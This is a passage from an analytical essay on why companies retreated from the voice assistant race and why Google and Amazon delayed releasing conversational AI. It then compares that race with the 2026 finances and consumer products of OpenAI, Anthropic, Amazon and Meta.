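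European regulators could have imposed a much larger fine, up to about $11 billion for Amazon in 2019, or nearly twice what its devices lost that year. No regulator imposed anything close to that over the recordings. A company that took the threat seriously could still keep its assistant and remove most of the risk by asking permission before anyone listened. Google and Apple paused human review within weeks and went on selling speakers.

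### The reasons executives gave

None of the executives who announced cuts blamed privacy. In November 2022, Dave Limp told Amazon's devices staff that the company faced "an unusual and uncertain macroeconomic environment" and that devices remained an important area of investment, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Begins Layoffs With Cuts to Entire Alexa Departments*. The next day, Andy Jassy wrote that Amazon had "hired rapidly" and that the economy was difficult, Subscription Insider reported. Andrew Bosworth said Portal would need too much time and money.

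Executives have little to gain from admitting that customers distrust them, so their silence about privacy is weak evidence. Amazon's internal documents are better evidence because the company did not write them for the public. *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* reports that the documents list privacy as an obstacle to growth and project years of losses. Of the two problems, Jassy told managers to fix the losses.

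In 2019 Nadella said that Microsoft could offer nothing in speakers that others could not. He gave another reason in early 2023, when he told the Financial Times that the voice assistants, including Microsoft's own, were "all dumb as a rock", Fortune (2023) reported. By then Microsoft was promoting products based on language models and had reason to disparage earlier assistants. The two reasons are compatible, and neither concerns privacy.

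### The evidence that privacy mattered

The surveys by NPR and Edison Research also contain the best evidence for the privacy explanation. *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2019* (2019) surveyed owners and non-owners in May 2019, a month after Bloomberg's report, and *The Smart Audio Report Spring 2020* (2020) repeated the questions the following year.

| | 2017 | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
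| Owners bothered that their speaker is always listening | 38% | 51% | 52% | 47% |
| Non-owners who gave this as a reason for not having one | – | 58% | 66% | 51% |

People who wanted a speaker but had not bought one were the most likely customers. The share of them who gave constant listening as a reason for not buying rose from 36 per cent in 2017 to 55 per cent in 2019, while the share who thought speakers were too expensive fell from 60 to 53 per cent. MarTech's *Privacy issues may be hurting smart speaker market growth* concluded from this survey that privacy was starting to hurt sales and perhaps use, since 21 per cent of owners said they used their speaker less than in their first month.

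NPR and Edison published no comparable figures for early 2019, so it is unclear how much of the increase came before Bloomberg's report. Some distrust certainly came before it, since *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018) found that many people without a speaker either saw no use for one or did not trust the companies. The evidence from declining use is even weaker. The share of owners who said they used their speaker less was 17 per cent in 2020 and again 21 per cent in 2022, and both times at least twice as many said they used it more.

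Half of speaker owners were bothered by the loss of privacy. Ownership rose from 23 to 35 per cent in the years when these worries were at their highest, so many people must have bought a speaker despite them. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* describes some users as resigned to losing privacy in return for convenience. In 2019, 60 per cent of non-owners said they did not need a speaker, slightly more than the share who gave constant listening as a reason. Respondents could agree with several reasons, so the survey cannot show how many would have bought a speaker but for their privacy concerns.

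Privacy concerns may have hurt revenue more than sales. Two thirds of speaker owners told Pew Research Center in 2019 that they would not want their speaker to take more account of their interests if that meant collecting more personal data. Targeted advertising depends on that exchange. Carpenter noted in 2022 that Amazon could put more adverts into Alexa, but that reports about its recordings had already made customers wary. Nearly three quarters of owners whose speaker had suggested a purchase without being asked told NPR and Edison that this bothered them at least a little.

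The privacy and revenue explanations overlap. An assistant that people trusted completely might have earned more from adverts and recommendations, but most requests would still have given its owner little to sell.

### What a proper test would need

No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the 2019 disclosures on sales or use. The research on smart speaker privacy that Schönherr and colleagues reviewed in 2020 was mostly surveys and interviews about how people felt. Outside researchers have collected two sets of logs of what owners asked their speakers, but one ends in 2017 and the other starts in 2021.

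Sales figures alone cannot show whether privacy concerns reduced demand, because prices changed too. Amazon sold the Echo Dot for $22 in July 2019, the same month the Google and Siri stories came out. If the stories put off some buyers and the low price attracted more, sales would still rise.

The dates of the disclosures would make a good test possible. Reporters examined Alexa closely in April 2019 and Google's assistant only in July, so Google's customers could serve as a comparison group for the three months in between. With A for the average number of daily requests in Alexa households, G for the same figure in Google households, and 1 and 2 for the periods before and after Bloomberg's report,

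effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (G₂ − G₁)

Suppose, with invented figures, that requests fell from 18 to 17.5 a day in Alexa households and rose from 23 to 23.8 in Google households. The estimated effect is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 requests a day. Subtracting the change in Google households removes anything that affected both groups, such as people spending less time at home as the weather improves. The estimate would probably be too small, because Bloomberg also mentioned Google's reviewers and some Google owners may have reacted. A researcher could repeat the test in July, comparing Dutch-speaking Google owners, whose recordings had leaked, with Google owners elsewhere.

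Amazon and Google hold the necessary records. *The Effect of Voice AI on Consumer Purchase and Search Behavior* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2021) used comparable data, an online retailer's records of each customer's browsing and purchases, to study how voice shopping affected spending. A researcher without a company's help could ask volunteers to download their old histories, but the owners most worried about privacy are the most likely to have deleted theirs.

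### Why then, if the money had been missing all along?

Amazon lost more than $6 billion on devices in 2019 but did not make large cuts for another three years. The lack of revenue was constant, so something else must have determined when the cuts came.

Market saturation was part of what ended the race. Amazon concluded in an internal analysis in 2020 that the smart speaker market had "passed its growth phase", according to Anand. In June 2022 Strategy Analytics' *Global Smart Speaker Shipments Declined 5% in 1Q22* reported only the second year-on-year fall in the market's history. It attributed the fall to the war in Ukraine, a component shortage and lockdowns in China, but also said that most Americans who wanted an Echo or a Google speaker probably had one. Selling fewer speakers at a loss saves money, but Amazon had justified the losses as the cost of gaining new households, and few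 were left.

The end of the pandemic boom made this look more sudden than it was. Amazon shipped 20.2 million speakers in the United States in the last quarter of 2020 and 4.3 million a year later, according to Omdia. Managers who had expected the 2020 growth to continue would have been badly disappointed.

Higher interest rates and the weak economy help explain why so many technology companies cut jobs in the same few months. Amazon had paused hiring across its offices in early November 2022, before it announced the layoffs (Hadero, 2022, *Amazon pauses hiring*). But the economy does not explain why Amazon chose to make its deepest cuts in devices, a division that had been losing money for years.

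New leadership probably mattered more. Jassy was reportedly less enthusiastic about Alexa than Bezos had been, and he judged devices more strictly by excluding downstream impact.

Much of the revenue was missing because the assistants relied on fixed lists of commands. An assistant that could choose among flights or plan a week's meals would have handled requests that lead to purchases. This limit dated from 2014, so like the missing revenue, it cannot explain why the race ended when it did. ChatGPT did not set off Amazon's layoffs, which began two weeks before OpenAI released it, but it affected what Amazon and Google did next. Both kept their assistants and began to rebuild them.

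The most likely explanation is that missing revenue made a retreat probable, and that market saturation, a new chief executive and higher interest rates determined when Amazon retreated. Microsoft did not need those pressures to retreat, because it had the least to gain from a speaker and could see that by 2019.

### Did the race end?

The competition that began in 2014 ended in the sense that companies stopped selling speakers far below cost to win new households, stopped courting skill developers, and mostly stopped launching new general-purpose assistants for the home. The products did not disappear. Amazon and its partners had sold around 500 million Alexa devices by 2024, according to Fortune, and Edison estimates that there were 112 million American owners in January 2026, more than in any earlier year.

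In 2020, House staff cited a forecast that three quarters of American homes would have a smart speaker by 2025, but only about half do. Sales are also shrinking. TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* (2026) forecasts that worldwide shipments will fall by 6 per cent this year because owners replace their speakers less often, new models add little, and phones and televisions have assistants too.

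Amazon and Google therefore cut back, while Microsoft and Facebook left the race. Apple and the Chinese companies never retreated enough to count as doing either. The market is also still open to newcomers. Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI is developing a portable device without a screen.

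## Why did the assistants' owners not release conversational AI first?

Google announced its first chatbot built on a language model almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Amazon published two large models under the Alexa name in the summer of 2022. Neither company let customers talk to these models through its assistant. Google's executives held back a chatbot that worked fairly well, mainly because they feared that false or offensive replies would damage the company's reputation and its search business. Amazon had less to hold back, because it built its models mostly to recognise commands. Google announced a public chatbot within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, but Google, Amazon and Apple then needed years to build one that could also control devices in the home reliably.

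### Google's chatbots

In January 2020, Google researchers described Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It took in up to seven turns of a conversation and predicted the next reply, without matching what the user said to a list of commands.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) scored chatbots by asking people to judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. The score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. A simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70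 per cent of the time but scored only 35 per cent overall.

In free conversation, people scored 86 per cent, Meena 79 per cent, and the older chatbots Mitsuku and Cleverbot 56 per cent each. An earlier version of Meena scored 72 per cent and repeated itself towards the end of about a third of its conversations. In one, it repeatedly told a user that it would love to go to Japan. A rule that blocked repeated replies mostly fixed this.

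These results are weak evidence of how well Meena would have worked as a voice assistant in a kitchen. Adiwardana and colleagues noted that their fixed set of test conversations had no questions like how fast a cheetah runs or what one plus one is. The free conversations in their tests lasted at least 14 turns, whereas more than half of the Google Assistant sessions that Trippas and colleagues studied consisted of a single entry.

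Google presented Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, playing the dwarf planet Pluto in one and a paper aeroplane in the other. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) found that a larger model gave better replies but not much safer ones. To make the model safer, they paid people to label replies that broke a list of safety rules, then trained it on those labels to predict which of its own replies would break them.

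LaMDA prepared each reply in stages. It generated several candidates, discarded those it rated as too likely to be unsafe, and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the chance that a human judge would give the reply that mark. It then checked the winner by sending queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrote the reply to fit what came back. In one conversation about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the first draft said that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, who was about 80 when she held her first solo exhibition. Two searches turned up nothing to support this, and the final reply mentioned her Japanese flower arranging instead.

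Even with these checks, LaMDA could trace only 73.2 per cent of its replies about the outside world to known sources. The others may have been true, but users would have had no easy way to tell. When Thoppilan and colleagues had it recommend music, a task similar to what people asked of their speakers, judges found 57 per cent of its messages helpful. About 9 per cent recommended no music, and 7 per cent contained a broken link. The researchers described LaMDA as a recipe from which Google might eventually make finished products.

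### Amazon's models

Amazon used its first large model to improve the command-and-control design. In *Alexa Teacher Model*, FitzGerald, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2022) trained a network with up to 9.3 billion parameters, then trained much smaller ones to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The smallest had 17 million parameters, because Alexa had to answer quickly and within strict memory limits. These small models still matched each request to an intent and filled in the slots.

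Extra training on customers' past requests helped a model with 170 million parameters make 2.9 per cent fewer errors in recognising intents, and 7.7 per cent fewer in filling slots, than a model about 14 times its size trained only on public text.

In August 2022 Amazon followed this with a model that could write text. *AlexaTM 20B* (Soltan, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model beat GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, on two standard sets of language tests with about an eighth of the parameters. It was weaker than much larger models at reasoning, and it produced more toxic text when given toxic prompts. Amazon had trained it on 128 graphics chips for 120 days, which a company that rents out computing power could easily afford. A month later, *LINGUIST* (2022) described using a smaller related model to write labelled example commands. Amazon was automating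 the manual work behind the old Alexa rather than replacing the assistant.

| Model | Announced | Largest version | What the company did with it before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena (Google) | January 2020 | 2.6 billion parameters | Kept it inside the company |
| LaMDA (Google) | May 2021 | 137 billion | Tested it for Google Assistant; opened a restricted trial in August 2022 |
| Alexa Teacher Model (Amazon) | June 2022 | 9.3 billion | Used it to train small models that recognise commands |
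| AlexaTM 20B (Amazon) | August 2022 | 20 billion | Published it for researchers |

### The attempts to put LaMDA into Google Assistant

The fullest account of what happened inside Google is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Google engineer Daniel De Freitas began Meena as a side project. Noam Shazeer joined him later. Shazeer had helped invent the Transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT.

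The Meena team first asked to release the chatbot in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, then Meena's product manager, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Google gave a similar reason in public when it announced Meena. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google would not offer a demonstration for now because safety and bias were difficult to deal with.

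In 2020 De Freitas and Shazeer also began looking for ways to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team tested it for answering questions, but executives would not allow a public demonstration. When Google presented LaMDA in 2021, it said it hoped to use the model to improve products including the Assistant. Sundar Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which let people talk to invented characters.

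Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer it dismissed that year after he claimed LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine said Google dropped the plan because his claims were causing controversy inside the company. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, and Google said his concerns had no merit. In August 2022, Google let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to a few set activities, including a conversation about dogs.

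### False and offensive answers

The best-supported explanation is that the companies feared conversational AI would give bad answers. Part of the evidence is that Google gave this reason in January 2020, long before it needed an excuse for being late. Its staff also had in mind Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users provoked it into praising Hitler.

Google kept to this position after ChatGPT appeared. At a staff meeting in December 2022, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, answered that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation, according to CNBC's account, which Entrepreneur quoted. Pichai and Dean also told staff that Google's models were as capable as OpenAI's, The Decoder reported.

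A speaker reads out one answer and cannot show links, so people would find it harder to check such a model's answers in an assistant than in search. Mistakes might matter less in an assistant, since 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023) argued that people expect great accuracy from Google's search engine, while requests to the Assistant are shorter and often less important. But if each of the Assistant's 500 million monthly users had asked LaMDA one factual question a month, it would have given about 134 million answers a month that nobody could trace to a source.

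OpenAI had once been cautious too, and at first withheld GPT-2 from the public for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. But by 2022 it had much less to lose than Google, because it had no assistant with half a billion users and no search engine whose reputation a chatbot could damage.

### The cost of each reply

Thoppilan and colleagues don't say what a LaMDA reply cost, but given their method, replies were probably expensive. The largest version had about 8,000 times as many parameters as the smallest model Amazon trained for Alexa. For each reply, it had to generate several candidates and then do more computation for each search.

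If each request cost a hypothetical one cent, a household that made 18 requests a day would cost the company $65.70 a year, nearly the price of three Echo Dots on Prime Day 2019. Amazon and Google were already losing money on speakers, so this expense would have been a good reason not to use a large model for every timer request.

Cost does not explain why Google refused to show Meena to a limited group of outsiders, since serving a few thousand users would have cost it very little. The people who described Google's refusals to the Wall Street Journal did not mention cost either.

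### The threat to search advertising

Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned most of its nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue from search advertising. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives worried public demonstrations of AI could hurt that business.

A company in this position has a weaker reason to release a new product than a newcomer does, because some of the new income replaces income it already has. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot would earn Google $2 billion a year but cost it $6 billion a year in lost search profit, leaving it $4 billion worse off. If a rival releases a chatbot first and the $6 billion disappears anyway, Google gains $2 billion a year by releasing its own. A rival's release can therefore reverse the decision even if the technology stays the same.

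The wish to protect search income explains Google's caution about search better than its caution about the Assistant. People seldom searched the web through the Assistant, so adding LaMDA to it would have put little search income at risk. Nor does it explain Amazon's choices, because Amazon had no comparable search engine to protect.

### Joining conversation to commands

Voice assistants have to carry out actions as well as talk. LaMDA could already use a calculator and a search system, but those tools only return text, so a bad query did little harm. A language model that controlled a door lock could misunderstand a request and leave the front door unlocked.

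Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone had shown that a language model could operate other people's devices from ordinary speech. In *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, a Fortune investigation (Goldman, 2024), a researcher who interned on the Alexa team soon after ChatGPT's release said nobody had yet proved that a model could turn "I can't see, turn it all on" into a command to the lights. A former manager who had worked on Alexa's smart-home features said that even the best models of mid-2024 still struggled to turn a spoken conversation into an action in other software.

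The old assistants were dull, but they did simple things dependably, and customers would notice any decline. If a household gives 18 commands a day, an assistant that carries out 99 per cent of them correctly fails once every five or six days. At 95 per cent, it fails almost every day. An assistant that was more interesting to talk to but sometimes failed to turn on the heating would have seemed worse to most customers.

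This difficulty is a good reason for keeping LaMDA out of Google Assistant, and it probably explains most of the delay since 2023. But Google could still have released a chatbot on its own web page, as OpenAI did.

### What went wrong inside Amazon

Goldman interviewed more than a dozen former employees who had worked on AI for Alexa. One, a senior data scientist, said he had warned his managers about the new kind of AI in mid-2022 but could not persuade them to change course. Former staff said Amazon's language models were nowhere near ready for customers at the time. After ChatGPT appeared, executives spent the Christmas period pressing teams for products.

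In September 2023 Dave Limp demonstrated a conversational Alexa to reporters, and Amazon said a free preview would soon reach customers in the United States, but that did not happen. A former employee said that the new Alexa "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria", Amazon's tests for a release. Like other language models, it sometimes invented facts or produced toxic text, and a former manager said it was very hard to test such a system thoroughly enough to release it.

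The employees also blamed Alexa's data. Customers had spent years speaking to Alexa in short commands, which one machine learning scientist called "Alexa language". Amazon had few examples of the longer conversations it now wanted people to have, so its teams generated artificial ones. Mihail Eric, a scientist who left Alexa in 2021, disagreed. He said that Amazon's 500 million devices gave it an enormous advantage in data, but that bureaucracy had wasted it. FitzGerald and colleagues' results suggest that both views are partly right, since customers' requests helped Alexa to recognise commands but contained little conversation.

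Amazon was short of other resources too. A former research scientist said the company had trained the new Alexa model on 3 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that a model processes, compared with 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. He said the model had 100 billion parameters to Llama 3's 70 billion, so its size was probably not the problem. Two sources said the team lacked the newest chips, and some said Amazon gave priority to AI products for its cloud customers.

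The division's structure made matters worse. Separate groups ran Alexa's music, shopping and home features, each with hundreds of employees. One group's extra training could undo another's, because later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. One scientist compared finding a balance across 12 such groups to a lottery. Another former employee thought Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but said managers wanted to abandon the old one.

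Amazon denied much of this. A spokesperson called the researchers' details "dated" and said the company had hundreds of thousands of suitable chips. She denied that the new Alexa was a low priority and that privacy concerns had kept the team from using Claude, a language model from Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested $4 billion. She declined to show how the team was using it. She said Amazon was still testing the conversational feature with small groups of customers. Many of Goldman's sources had left Amazon within the previous six months, so their information was fairly recent, but some had lost their jobs in layoffs and all spoke anonymously.

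These problems better explain why Amazon was slow after ChatGPT than why it did not release a chatbot earlier. Before November 2022, the new Alexa model did not exist, and few managers were asking for one.

### Rebuilding Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri

In March 2023 The New York Times declared that the voice assistants had lost the AI race. Pixel Envy's reply, *The New York Times Declares That Voice Assistants Have Lost*, pointed out that Siri and Alexa are only brand names and their owners could replace the technology underneath. All three companies set out to do that, but it took much longer than the reply's author probably expected.

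Amazon announced its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, in February 2025, 17 months after Limp's demonstration. It admitted customers gradually and opened the service to everyone in the United States a year later. Alexa+ sends each request to whichever of several language models suits it, including Amazon's own and Claude. The model then uses what Amazon calls experts, sets of instructions and software connections for one type of task, such as controlling lights or booking a restaurant. This addresses the difficulty of combining conversation with commands, because the model interprets the request and conventional software carries it out. Amazon (2026) said in October that hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa, and announced a speaker with a camera that can explain the rules of a board game when someone holds up the box.

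Google built its chatbot, Bard (later renamed Gemini), separately from the Assistant. From February 2024, owners of Android phones could choose Gemini as their assistant. At first it could not play music or run routines, the sequences of actions people had set up in the Assistant, so some users lost features by switching. Google planned to move most phones to Gemini during 2025, but that December it extended the change into 2026. In October 2025 it had begun offering Gemini on its speakers to people who signed up for early access.

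Apple has had the most trouble. In June 2024 it announced a Siri that would understand what was on the screen and act across apps, and it also connected Siri to ChatGPT. Goldman reported that Apple, like Amazon, had spent too little on specialist staff and chips. In March 2025 Apple postponed the most ambitious features. According to Bloomberg, Craig Federighi, its head of software, later told staff that the company had tried to combine its old command system with a new one based on language models, and that the result was not good enough. The former Alexa manager had expected Amazon to need two systems as well, and Apple's experience suggests that two such systems are hard to combine. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Gemini, including those for the more capable Siri, which Apple promised for that year.

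### Did competition override caution?

Competition is the better explanation for the timing of Google's chatbot. In December 2022 Google's executives told staff that their models matched OpenAI's and that the company was right to hold them back. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, which used LaMDA, one day before Microsoft presented a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Google's technology cannot have improved much in those two months. Google told the Journal that it often reconsiders its conditions for releasing products, and that it wanted to get Bard to testers, even though it was not perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots.

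Bard then made the kind of mistake Google had feared. A promotional demonstration contained a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply, Fortune (2023) reported. In April, Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former workers and reported that employees had begged Google not to launch Bard and that the company had overruled an internal risk evaluation that found Bard unready for general use. Two years later, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments for such models, according to Fortune (2025). Google published a short report within weeks.

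ChatGPT gave Google more than a reason to hurry. Google had only been able to guess how the public would react to a chatbot that made things up, and now it could see that millions of people would use one despite its errors. This weakened the reputational argument against release, since errors that might have been a scandal for the first company to release a chatbot were now a familiar fault of the whole industry.

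Google remained somewhat cautious. Fortune (2023) reported that when Google reorganised the Assistant team in 2023, it shelved a chatbot for teenagers and young adults, though its reasons were unclear. Google could have faced the same problems as Character.AI, which De Freitas and Shazeer founded to release what Google would not. Character.AI became popular with young users and later faced lawsuits over the deaths of some who were minors. Google hired both men back in August 2024, according to NBC Chicago.

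Amazon and Apple were under the same pressure as Google, and both promised more than they could deliver, but unlike the chatbot companies, they delayed their new assistants when these did not work well enough. They first needed better models and better ways of connecting them to other software. They also had a commercial reason to wait, because hundreds of millions of people already relied on the old assistants and would notice immediately if a command to turn off the lights failed.

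## How closely does today's AI competition resemble the voice assistant race?

Today's AI competition closely resembles the voice assistant race in the consumer market but very little in the business market. Amazon again gives its assistant away with another product, and companies are again fighting over whose assistant can reach whose customers. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop language models and have no older business to fund them, already take in billions of dollars a month, mostly from companies that pay for the work the models do, and no company in the voice race had customers like that.

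### Who pays

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that most of this came from customers who pay for each token the models process, and a smaller part came from subscriptions. Extra requests from customers who pay per token therefore bring Anthropic more revenue, whereas an extra request to Alexa usually only cost Amazon money.

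Another difference is that Amazon paid outside developers to build Alexa skills, while software companies now pay Anthropic and OpenAI to use their models in products.

OpenAI earns less and loses far more. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company is still far from profitable. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives its operating loss and adds that most of its sales now come from businesses.

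| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | about 50% | about 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Operating costs per dollar of revenue | $2.09 | $1.03 |

Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. It blamed the change mainly on computing power it had to rent at short notice, and also on $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, its profit margin was 15 per cent, down from 19. That measure is generous, since paying staff in shares costs other shareholders something.

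OpenAI's operating losses in the second and third quarters of 2026 came to $21 billion, nearly as much as Amazon's devices business lost in the five years to 2021. But OpenAI's revenue grew by half in a single quarter, while Amazon's teams had to estimate how much revenue their speakers generated. The voice race is a poor guide to AI sold to businesses because revenue, which was missing then, is growing quickly now.

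### What each use costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of running a language model to reach a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

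Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one finding that token prices may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Another finding is that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

A 13-fold fall in price would cut the yearly cost of serving a household that makes 18 one-cent requests a day from $65.70 to $5.05. But Amazon reports that people talk to the new Alexa two to three times as much as before, which would raise the cost to between $10 and $15. It also reports that they ask Alexa to do more complex things, which need more computing.

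Total spending has risen even though answers have become cheaper, because customers use the models more and companies keep training larger ones. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold over the same year.

OpenAI's margins have been thinner. From August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026). That left about $2 billion for other running costs, before any spending on new models.

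Whether a company should welcome heavy use depends on how it charges. A customer who pays by the token is worth more as she uses more, but a subscriber on a flat fee is worth less and eventually costs more than she pays. DSHR's Blog (2026), which is sceptical of the industry's finances, quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that a subscriber who uses a quarter of the permitted amount costs at least 25 per cent more than the fee. It calls even this estimate too favourable to the company, because the estimate assumes that tokens sell for four times what they cost to produce. Flat subscriptions and free assistants share Alexa's old problem, though falling prices make it milder each year.

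### Could the losses hide profits?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can report growing losses even if each of its models makes money, because training the next model costs more than the last one earns. Dubach sets out the argument and its weak points in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*. In the hypothetical example below, each model costs five times as much to train as the one before and earns twice its training cost the following year.

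| Year | Earned from last year's model | Spent on training the next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $1 billion | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $2 billion | $5 billion | −$3 billion |
| 3 | $10 billion | $25 billion | −$15 billion |
| 4 | $50 billion | nothing | +$50 billion |

The company's results get worse every year until it stops training, when it has an overall profit of $31 billion. That outcome depends almost entirely on the last model, which accounts for $25 billion of the $31 billion spent. If cheaper competitors cut that model's earnings from $50 billion to $10 billion, the company loses $9 billion overall.

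Dubach points to this danger, since models that anyone can download shorten the time an expensive model can sell at a high price. A company also can't stop training unless its customers will stay when a rival continues, so its choice is much like the one in a war of attrition.

Amazon's estimates of downstream impact also turned losses into gains on paper, but Amodei bases his argument on money that customers paid for the model itself. The doubtful part of his argument is his assumption about how long they will keep paying.

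### Who covers the losses

Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft paid for their voice assistants with profits from other products, and large companies still fund much of the spending on AI. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, independent technology analyst Benedict Evans puts the infrastructure spending of the four biggest cloud companies at about $400 billion in 2025, with at least $650 billion announced for 2026. He points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have no such income from other businesses.

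AI companies such as OpenAI rely on investors, some of whom are also their suppliers. Evans (2026) reported in February that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would invest $30 billion in OpenAI instead of the $100 billion it had announced the year before. OpenAI also reduced its stated infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion with no end date to $600 billion by 2030.

Outside investors can lose patience faster than a rich parent company. Amazon's device losses from 2017 to 2021 became public only in 2024, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic now have to explain theirs every quarter. In October 2026 OpenAI reported revenue at a yearly rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier. Landymore describes how the gap set off talk of a bubble.

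Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover operating losses at the third quarter's rate for more than 60 years. But it has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the current rate. Amazon cut its Alexa costs by laying people off, but layoffs would do little to cut costs at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic takes in roughly $14 million a year per employee and OpenAI roughly $6.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so most of their costs are in chips and data centres.

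These commitments could delay a retreat and make it more damaging. A company with long contracts must pay for the computing power even if it quits, so it will tend to keep going unless it can sell that power to someone else. If its revenue then stops growing, it may fail outright, a risk Amazon never faced with its speakers.

### Alexa+, Dots, Muse and Character.AI

The consumer products are much closer to the old race. Alexa+ is now free for all Prime members on Echo devices, tablets, the web and a phone app (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). When Amazon announced it in 2025, it priced it at $19.99 a month for everyone else, more than Prime itself cost. So the return on Alexa+ depends mostly on how many people join or stay in Prime because of the assistant, and Amazon never found a reliable way to measure that.

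Amazon has at least changed what it charges for hardware. Its new Echo Dot costs $99.99, almost exactly what analysts at Techsponential had recommended, though Amazon may well discount it.

OpenAI has charged for its assistants from the start. On 2 December 2026 it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Like the old counts of Alexa devices, that figure does not show how often people use the product, and an agent is easy to set up.

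ChatGPT has a far larger audience, but most of its users use it infrequently. Evans reported in early 2026 that it had 800 to 900 million weekly users, of whom only 5 per cent paid, and that 80 per cent had sent it fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. In the logs that Ammari collected, Alexa owners gave 18 commands a day on the days they used their speaker. Frequent use did not make Alexa profitable, so infrequent use does not necessarily mean ChatGPT will fail. It matters more whether people ask for things worth paying for, since a request to compare mortgages is worth more to a seller than a request for a timer.

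OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. That is about 2.5 per cent of its revenue, or little more than a dollar per weekly user. Adverts on a screen interrupt people less than adverts on a speaker, so this income could grow a lot. User growth is less certain. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in May that the growth of consumer AI apps had flattened and that OpenAI had missed its target of a billion active ChatGPT users by the end of 2025.

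Character.AI, De Freitas and Shazeer's chatbot company, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which a court still has to approve. Its exit looks a little like those of Cortana and Portal, except that Character.AI had no parent company to absorb its losses. It also had lawsuits to fight, so money may not fully explain its failure.

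### Amazon's shop and other companies' agents

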